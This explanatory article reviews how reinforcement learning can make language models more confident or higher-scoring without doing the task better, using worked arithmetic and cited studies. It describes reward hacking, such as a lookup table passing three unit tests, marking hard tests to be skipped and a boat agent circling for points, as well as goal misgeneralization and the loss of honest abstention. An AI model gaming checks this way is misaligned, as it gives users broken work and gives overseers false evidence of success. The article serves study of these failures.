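# How reinforcement learning can make a model surer of a shortcut without making it better at the task

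## What does it mean for training to raise confidence without improving results?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, apply it after first training the model to predict text. It has made those models much better at mathematics and programming. It can also make a model more certain, or more convincing, without improving its work, because the score is only a proxy for the quality of the work.

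The model being trained is called the *policy*. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is usually a prompt and the action is a whole reply, so the policy assigns a probability to each possible reply. A complete reply sampled from the policy during training is called a *rollout*.

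In an exercise from Lambert's book, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The check runs the function on three inputs: 0 should give 0, 1 should give 1, and 10 should give 55. A reply that passes all three tests earns a reward of 1. People want a function that works for every n, which is the *intended outcome*, but training maximises the score from the three tests, which is the *proxy reward*.

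Now suppose a reply contains only a lookup table with those three entries. It earns the full reward. The table is a *shortcut*, a way of earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task. Raising the reward this way is *reward hacking*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another example, a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race. The table is also *brittle*, because it works under training conditions but fails when somebody asks for the eleventh number instead of the tenth.

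All of this can happen without the model reasoning about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model represents what its grader rewards and acts on that, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They point out that a policy can hack rewards out of narrow habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

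### Where the reward comes from

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The most common kind of reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73 per cent. The reward model then scores fresh rollouts, far more than people could read. Lambert calls it a proxy objective. It approximates human preferences, which only approximate the quality of the reply.

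*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, called the *verifier*. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the program runs unit tests like the three above. The reward is usually 1 or 0. Most RLVR setups don't use a learned reward model because, according to Lambert, models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. How far that holds depends on the check. Wrong code can pass three unit tests much more easily than a wrong number can pass a comparison with the known answer, though bad reasoning can still produce the right number.

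Many training recipes use both verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model whose recipe others copied in 2025, went through large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and later through a stage that mixed the two kinds of reward. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model.

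### One group of eight rollouts

A reward is only a number, and the training algorithm needs a rule for turning it into a change in the policy. A widely used rule in RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The policy produces a group of rollouts for one prompt, and each rollout receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

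Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

If two of eight rollouts for the Fibonacci prompt pass the tests, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. These sum to 1.5 across the eight rollouts, and dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

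| Rollouts that pass, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large push, but the size of the whole group's update also depends on how mixed the results are. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a contrast between the average passing and the average failing rollout. The standard deviation peaks at an even split and is zero when all the rollouts get the same mark, so a unanimous group produces no update. If a policy passes a quarter of the time,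 about one in ten groups of eight rollouts will be unanimous by chance. Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44 per cent.

Suppose one of the two passing rollouts computes Fibonacci numbers and the other is the lookup table. Both receive an advantage of +1.73, because GRPO calculates advantages only from the rewards. The *reward-outcome gap* is the share of outputs that earn the proxy reward minus the share that achieve the intended outcome, here 2/8 − 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. If the policy comes to produce the table in all eight rollouts, the gap is 100 points. Every advantage is then zero because no rollout fails, so the prompt no longer changes the policy.

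### Four things called confidence

People who write about a model's confidence may mean any of four quantities.

Confidence can mean the probability that the policy assigns to its own output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these together to get the probability of a whole sequence, while others average them over the final answer only. Confidence can also mean agreement among rollouts, measured by asking the model the same question eight times, for example, and counting how often the most common answer appears. A model can also state its confidence in words, as when it writes "I am 90 per cent sure" after an answer. Finally, confidence can mean how sure a judge is of the output. The judge may be a person or another model, and may see only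 the text.

The probability a model gives its tokens can differ from how often its rollouts agree. A policy may have many wordings for one answer, so each rollout is improbable even though they all reach the same answer. Conversely, the answer's tokens can be nearly certain even when rollouts disagree, because a reasoning model usually settles on an answer in its reasoning before writing it down. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give this as the reason answer probability overstates how often their model is right.

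They also compared answer probability with stated confidence in the same RLVR-trained model, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the task used for training, answer probability scored 0.72, so the model's token probabilities held some information about which answers were right. The percentages it wrote scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. This is not very surprising, since nothing in the training had rewarded the percentages, and the model wrote them only because the evaluation prompt asked for them.

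Højmark and colleagues observe that when the judge is imperfect, a policy can come to optimize for what looks correct over what is correct. Its outputs can then become more persuasive with no change in the other three quantities.

### Measuring certainty, and measuring whether it is deserved

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outputs. With two possible answers at 50 per cent each, entropy is 1 bit. At 99 and 1 per cent, when the policy almost always gives the same answer, it is about 0.08 bits. *Sharpening* is the concentration of probability on fewer outputs.

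*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the sum over outputs of π log(π/π₀). Moving from a 50/50 split between two outputs to 99/1 gives a divergence of about 0.92 bits. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a multiple of this divergence, which keeps the policy from moving too far from π₀. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped this penalty as training runs grew longer and the rewards seemed less open to over-optimisation.

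A policy that gives the wrong answer 99 per cent probability has the same entropy, and the same divergence from its starting policy, as one that gives the right answer 99 per cent.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

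Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90 per cent confidence and five with 60 per cent, and gets three right in each group. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.285. If training then raises the model's confidence to 90 per cent on all ten questions, and it gets the same six right, accuracy stays at 60 per cent while average confidence rises from 75 to 90 per cent. ECE doubles to 0.30, and the Brier score rises to 0.33.

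ECE does not measure whether a model's confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 60 per cent confidence on all ten questions and got six right would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24. ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises towards a confidence that was always too high, so Ma and colleagues also report a version called positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

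### The CoinRun agent

The standard demonstration of brittleness, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a game-playing agent rather than a language model. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generated the training levels, so the agent could not memorise them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

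The raw success rate makes the problem look milder than it was. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels and tested the agent on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that only ran and jumped rightward got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference may come simply from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. They were promoting a proprietary remedy, but the comparison with the script does not depend on it.

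The agent also had something like confidence, in the form of a second network, the critic, which its training method uses to estimate how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from the game, Langosco and colleagues found that this estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore predicted reward even when there was none to get. Its estimate also didn't match the agent's behavior. It was highest just before the end wall, but when the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

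Unlike in the lookup table example, the reward in CoinRun was correct, because it was given for reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted. Running right reached the coin in training, so the reward-outcome gap was zero until the coin was moved. The training levels did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right", and the second appears to have been easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result, and in a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for its usual corner until they had scattered the goal over quite a large region. Researchers have since moved from single cases to populations of agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential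 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the training pipeline predicts what an agent will pursue, covering more than 100 pipelines, each tested on over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### The pattern to explain

Training can also worsen a language model's calibration without lowering its accuracy. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent. Averaged over six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3 to 53.9 per cent, while the calibration error of the model's stated confidence grew from 0.40 to 0.46. Ma and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also rose, but so did positive calibration error,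 from 0.312 to 0.362.

Rising confidence therefore doesn't prove that training has failed, since it can accompany real improvement. The case that needs explaining is when the proxy reward and confidence, in at least one of its four senses, both rise while the intended outcome stays flat or falls.

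## How does reinforcement learning come to favour a shortcut and grow sure of it?

Suppose a policy can attempt a coding task in two ways. The sound method passes the automatic check 80 per cent of the time and also does what people want 80 per cent of the time. The shortcut passes 95 per cent of the time but does what people want only 30 per cent of the time. When training starts, the policy takes the shortcut in one attempt out of five, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.83 and its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70.

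Now let each strategy's share of the attempts grow in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

new share = old share × (1 + strategy's reward − average reward)

In the first round the shortcut is 0.12 above the average, so its share rises from 20 to 22.4 per cent, while the sound method is 0.03 below and falls from 80 to 77.6 per cent. As the shortcut spreads, it pulls the average up and its lead over the average shrinks, but some lead remains as long as any attempts are sound. The shortcut accounts for 52 per cent of attempts after ten rounds and 84 per cent after twenty, and it passes 95 per cent in the twenty-ninth.

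| Share of the shortcut | Reward | True success | Reward-outcome gap | Entropy over strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 70% | 13 points | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 87.5% | 55% | 32.5 points | 1.00 bits |
| 80% | 92% | 40% | 52 points | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 94.25% | 32.5% | 61.75 points | 0.29 bits |

True success falls by more than half while the reward climbs, because the rule contains no term for true success. The policy also ends up much surer of what it will do. Its entropy first rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two strategies, as the shortcut catches up with the method the policy started with, and then falls. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives that, to a first approximation, an update changes entropy by minus the step size times the covariance between an output's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the outputs the policy already favours also score above average,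 which is true of the shortcut only after its probability passes 50 per cent.

Real training is messier than this model, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the model some support by showing that GRPO, without noise, moves probability from below-average to above-average types of output. The proportional rule, which evolutionary game theorists call the replicator equation, is exact only for an idealised kind of training called natural gradient ascent. Ordinary gradient ascent follows a slightly different formula, which *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works out. If the shortcut has share x, it takes over at 2x(1 − x) times the speed given by the proportional rule. This is half speed at 50 per cent and about a fiftieth at 1 per cent, so a rare shortcut can stay rare for a long time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds the takeover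 up, multiplying the push by about 2.7 at the start and 4.3 at the end, but neither correction changes which strategy wins.

The model's most important assumption is that pass rates stay fixed. Training normally improves the sound method too, and if it raised that method's pass rate above 95 per cent, the same rule would drive out the shortcut. The model also leaves out sampling noise, differences between tasks, intermediate strategies, and a KL penalty, which might stop the shortcut from taking over completely.

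### A sound reward also makes the policy more certain

Suppose the reward measured true success, so that the sound method earned 0.8 and the shortcut 0.3. The sound method would pass a 95 per cent share in three rounds. At exactly 95 per cent, true success would be 77.5 per cent and entropy would be 0.29 bits, the same entropy as when the shortcut had that share.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also favours certainty when the policy cannot work out the answer. Suppose that, for one type of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and B is right the other 40, and the policy cannot tell the cases apart. Splitting its answers 60/40 to match earns it an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes it towards always answering A, although the evidence for A is no stronger than before.

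Training on text prediction creates the opposite incentive, because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual text. In the same example, the average loss is 0.67 for a 60/40 split and 0.98 for a 90/10 split. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why models tend to be well calibrated at the end of text-prediction training. If scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training should already have made that change.

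The best-known illustration is from 2023, when OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D matched how often each was correct, but afterwards they matched much less well. The charts are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

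Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms in the GRPO family naturally reduce entropy during training. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. They traced the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, meaning that it comes more from reinforcing successes than from suppressing failures.

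Clipping, a limit on how far a single batch can move a token's probability, contributes to the model's growing certainty. With the usual setting, a token stops gaining once its probability has grown by a fifth. A token at 1 per cent can reach only about 1.2 per cent, while one at 80 per cent can reach 96. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent, entropy grew during training. But entropy still fell when they removed the limits, so clipping cannot be the only cause.

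They also tried making up to four updates from each batch of rollouts. Under the default limits, entropy fell faster and the reward on training problems rose, but average accuracy on separate mathematics tests improved by less than 1 per cent. In another run, they added a bonus whenever entropy dropped too low, which kept it near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, then rose above that of the ordinary run, so the model could evidently improve without the extra certainty.

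### Complete certainty is only one optimum

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about right-or-wrong rewards. In Proposition 4.1, they state that without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct reply. They argue that expected accuracy is a linear function of the policy's probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible policies, where one reply has all the probability.

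That theorem guarantees only that some optimum lies at a corner. When several replies are correct, every mixture of them is also optimal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix before restricting themselves to the corners, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves it. For example, if there are ten correct wordings, a policy that gives each one a probability of 10 per cent has 3.3 bits of entropy and earns a reward of 1, the same reward as a policy that always uses one of them and has zero entropy.

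Which optimum the policy reaches depends on the training dynamics. For example, a policy might give two correct wordings 60 and 20 per cent of the probability, and a wrong answer the other 20. Under the replicator equation, outputs with equal rewards keep their ratio, so as the wrong answer disappears, the two wordings approach 75 and 25 per cent, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Ordinary gradient ascent adjusts the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Each score changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its reward minus the average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the average starts at 0.8, so the first wording's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second's at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first wording's score rises faster because the policy already produces that wording more often, and in the limit it takes all the probability.

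So the collapse that Ma and colleagues describe can happen, but their proposition does not show that it must. Chance can also contribute to the collapse. A correct wording that appears in 5 per cent of rollouts is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight, and if its share shrinks, the reward does not restore it.

### When GRPO's arithmetic favours overstatement

GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular cell measurement. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the true ones. With standard GRPO, the calibration error was 0.292. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the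 group's rewards, it was 0.036, and accuracy was almost the same (67 and 68 per cent).

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour an overconfident forecast. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and half the rollouts forecast 80 per cent while the other half forecast 90. If the event happens, the 90 per cent forecast scores 0.12 higher than the other. If it doesn't, it scores 0.69 lower. On average the 90 per cent forecast scores worse, since 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 is about −0.04. But the division turns every advantage into +1 or −1, whatever the size of the original difference. The 90 per cent forecast then has an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training reinforces it.

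According to *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting system trained without the division, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. The effect requires that the same question can turn out either way, so it does not apply directly to mathematics, where the answer is fixed.

### How certainty spreads to new questions

On the questions used in training, a reliable check makes wrong answers less likely, so the model mostly becomes more certain of right ones. Nothing corrects its answers to other questions, but the same network produces them, so its certainty can carry over even when its accuracy does not.

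A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of new questions with two possible answers each if it gives its preferred answer 60 per cent probability every time and is right on 60 per cent of them. If training on other questions then doubles the differences between the model's raw scores, the probability of the preferred answer rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, but the model still prefers the same answers and is still right on 60 per cent of the questions. Ma and colleagues give a related argument. A network's scores change smoothly as its input changes, so a policy that is almost certain of its answer to a training question will be almost certain of the same answer to similar questions, even though changing one number in a problem can make that answer wrong.

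Jin and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Before training, their model gave correct solutions a higher average token probability than incorrect ones. After GRPO on mathematics, both probabilities were higher and the gap was smaller. Entropy also fell on prompts outside mathematics, though by less. Overconfidence got worse when they added a small penalty for entropy and eased when they added a bonus for it. This makes it more likely that the loss of entropy is a cause of the overconfidence and doesn't just accompany it.

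The growth in Qwen3-8B's overconfidence that Ma and colleagues report is less clear-cut in their full results. Their text gives the rise in positive calibration error as a result for AIME 2024, but their results table lists the same figures as averages over five sets of problems. For AIME 2024 alone, the table shows a rise from 0.431 to 0.505, while accuracy went from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent. The averages over the five sets are:

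| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Overall calibration error (ECE) fell for both stated confidence and token probabilities. Overconfidence fell for the stated figures but rose for the token probabilities, and that rise is hard to interpret. The paper defines positive calibration error, its measure of overconfidence, as a part of ECE, so it cannot be larger, yet the reported 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The numbers would be consistent if the average covered only the answers in overconfident bins. The average confidence after GRPO, above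 0.98, is also hard to interpret. It is probably a per-token average or the confidence in a short final answer, because multiplying the probabilities of 1,000 tokens at 0.999 each gives only 0.37.

The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. After GRPO, both kinds of confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, and stated confidence did so only slightly better than chance.

### Guessing earns more than abstaining

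An unsure policy could also decline to answer, but a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a right answer scores one and both a mistake and "I don't know" score zero, "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. A guess with one chance in ten of being right still scores 0.1 on average. If each mistake instead lost nine points, guessing would score better than abstaining only when the model was more than 90 per cent sure. Their paper is mainly about benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, but the same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward.

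Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a hard question, and the policy abstains in six and guesses in two, once correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The wrong guess and the six abstentions get −0.38 each, so training penalizes an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. An abstention can never have a positive advantage, because it scores zero, the lowest possible reward. If both guesses are wrong, all eight rollouts score zero and don't change the policy.

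Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the result in four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, all with answers, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8 per cent of word problems that have no answer, down from 30 per cent, and the other three models refused 1 per cent or fewer. The training used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, so the drop in refusals is not unique to GRPO.

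They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9 per cent after ordinary training, even though all the added problems were mathematical. This is good evidence that the reward caused the loss of refusals. The refusal rates may exaggerate the loss, though, because only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box counted, and a model might have objected in some other way. Accuracy on a set of school-level problems fell from 90 to 85 per cent with the new mixture.

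A model can almost stop abstaining after learning to imitate another model, without any reinforcement learning of its own. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the factual questions that three versions of Qwen2.5-32B left unanswered. The instruction-tuned version left 2,492, one trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions that all three attempted, each was about 17 per cent accurate. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

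A model that abstains less often can still be better calibrated. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, while its non-reasoning predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, left 480. On the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6 against 27.5 per cent) and had a lower calibration error (0.317 against 0.496).

### Stated confidence can improve

Other reasoning models show the same improvement. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. They asked each model to reason about a question and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. Better accuracy cannot explain all of this, because on one set of factual questions the reasoning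 model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models do while answering, such as trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when they removed those behaviours from the text. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to work this way. Qwen3 should provide the cleanest test, because the same weights can answer with or without extended thinking. But the paper's tables give identical figures for Qwen3's thinking mode and a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error.

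These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the paired models also differ in other parts of their training. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B before and after training it with plain GRPO. The calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199 in mathematics and from 0.418 to 0.182 in code.

In mathematics, this drop of 0.273 almost matches the 26.7-point rise in accuracy, from 43.9 to 70.6 per cent, so the model's average confidence probably stayed about the same while its accuracy rose towards it. In code, accuracy rose by only 12.6 points, so the stated confidence probably fell as well. Calibration also improved on the subject that the model had not trained on. Training on mathematics alone lowered its calibration error in code from 0.418 to 0.315. By contrast, the model tested by Damani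 and colleagues became worse calibrated on unfamiliar sets of questions.

Fan and colleagues found that the AUROC of stated confidence in mathematics rose from 0.644 to 0.775, which also conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that it fell from 0.609 to 0.532 for the same base model. The two groups used different learning rates and different mixtures of test problems, and either difference might have contributed. In both cases the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so it did not constrain how stated confidence changed.

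## What happens when the reward is the model's own confidence?

A developer who has no answer key can still compute a reward from the model's own confidence. This assumes that a model is right more often when it is more confident, so training it to be confident should also train it to be right. Such rewards are easy to produce because they need only the questions, and they could in principle extend to problems whose answers nobody knows. They also make certainty the proxy reward, whereas in the cases so far it was a by-product of training.

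He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five of these rewards:

| Reward | Value for one rollout |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its answer is the most common among the N rollouts, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Output probability | Π pₜ(yₜ) |

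Here T is the number of tokens in the rollout, pₜ is the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary at position t, and yₜ is the token it wrote there. H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Self-certainty is therefore high when the model's predictions are far from uniform.

The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers. If eight rollouts answer 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7, 9 and 20, the three that answer 12 earn 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, whether or not 12 is right. The other four rewards depend on token probabilities throughout the reply, so different wording or length can raise a rollout's reward even if the answer stays the same.

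### How the majority answer takes over

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The best policy is π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy π affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

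With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for rollouts that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Reaching π* therefore multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the other weights alone. If the majority answer had share p, its new share is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

and its odds, p / (1 − p), have grown by a factor of e^(1/β).

In an example with β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The policy starts with 40 per cent probability on a wrong answer, 30 per cent on the correct one and 30 per cent spread over others. Each updated policy becomes the reference for the next update.

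| Full updates | Odds of the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 13.39 | 93% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while true success falls from 30 to 3.5 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 10 to about 90 percentage points. The correct answer becomes rarer at the same rate as the other minority answers because the reward treats them all the same.

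If the reference had stayed at the starting policy, the KL penalty would have held the wrong answer's probability at 64 per cent. In practice, β is usually far too small for that. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0.001, which makes the multiplier e^1000, so the model can become almost completely certain even with a fixed reference.

Sampling gives the correct answer a better chance than the table implies. In a group of eight rollouts from the starting policy, the correct answer outnumbers the leading wrong answer about 29 per cent of the time, and training then reinforces the correct answer instead. A run of such groups early in training can therefore reverse the outcome, though this is rarer with larger groups.

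### What the convergence theorem needs

In Theorem 1, He and colleagues generalise the calculation for a single problem, with one vote and one training step per round. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises every round. They conclude that the share approaches 1, and that the remaining gap, ε = 1 − p, shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round.

A rising share is not enough for this. A share of 40, 45, 47.5 and 48.75 per cent, halving its distance from 50 each time, rises in every round and never gets past 50. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a stronger condition, that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If a step covers the fraction η, and α stands for e^(1/β), then

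new ε = ε × [1 − η(α − 1)(1 − ε) / (α − (α − 1)ε)]

The proof uses 1 − η(α − 1)/α as an upper bound on the bracket, when it is actually a lower bound. The limit still follows, because the majority share never falls below its starting value. This keeps the bracket below a fixed number smaller than 1, so ε shrinks to zero.

The stated rate holds only for full updates, and only in the limit. In the example above, ε goes from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07. The successive updates multiply it by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and these factors approach e^(−1), or about 0.37. If each step covered half the distance to the full update, the factor would approach 0.68.

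For single problems, the limit seems to describe real training well. He et al. trained a model on four problems separately, taking each vote among 1,024 rollouts. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to more than 98 per cent after 50 steps. However, such large groups remove most of the chance variation in the vote, and ordinary runs use between 8 and 32 rollouts.

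### Early gains, then collapse

The main experiments in the same paper used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the known answers on three separate sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on those problems fell. The rewards also agreed less and less with those the known answers would have given.

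He et al. then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for all five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

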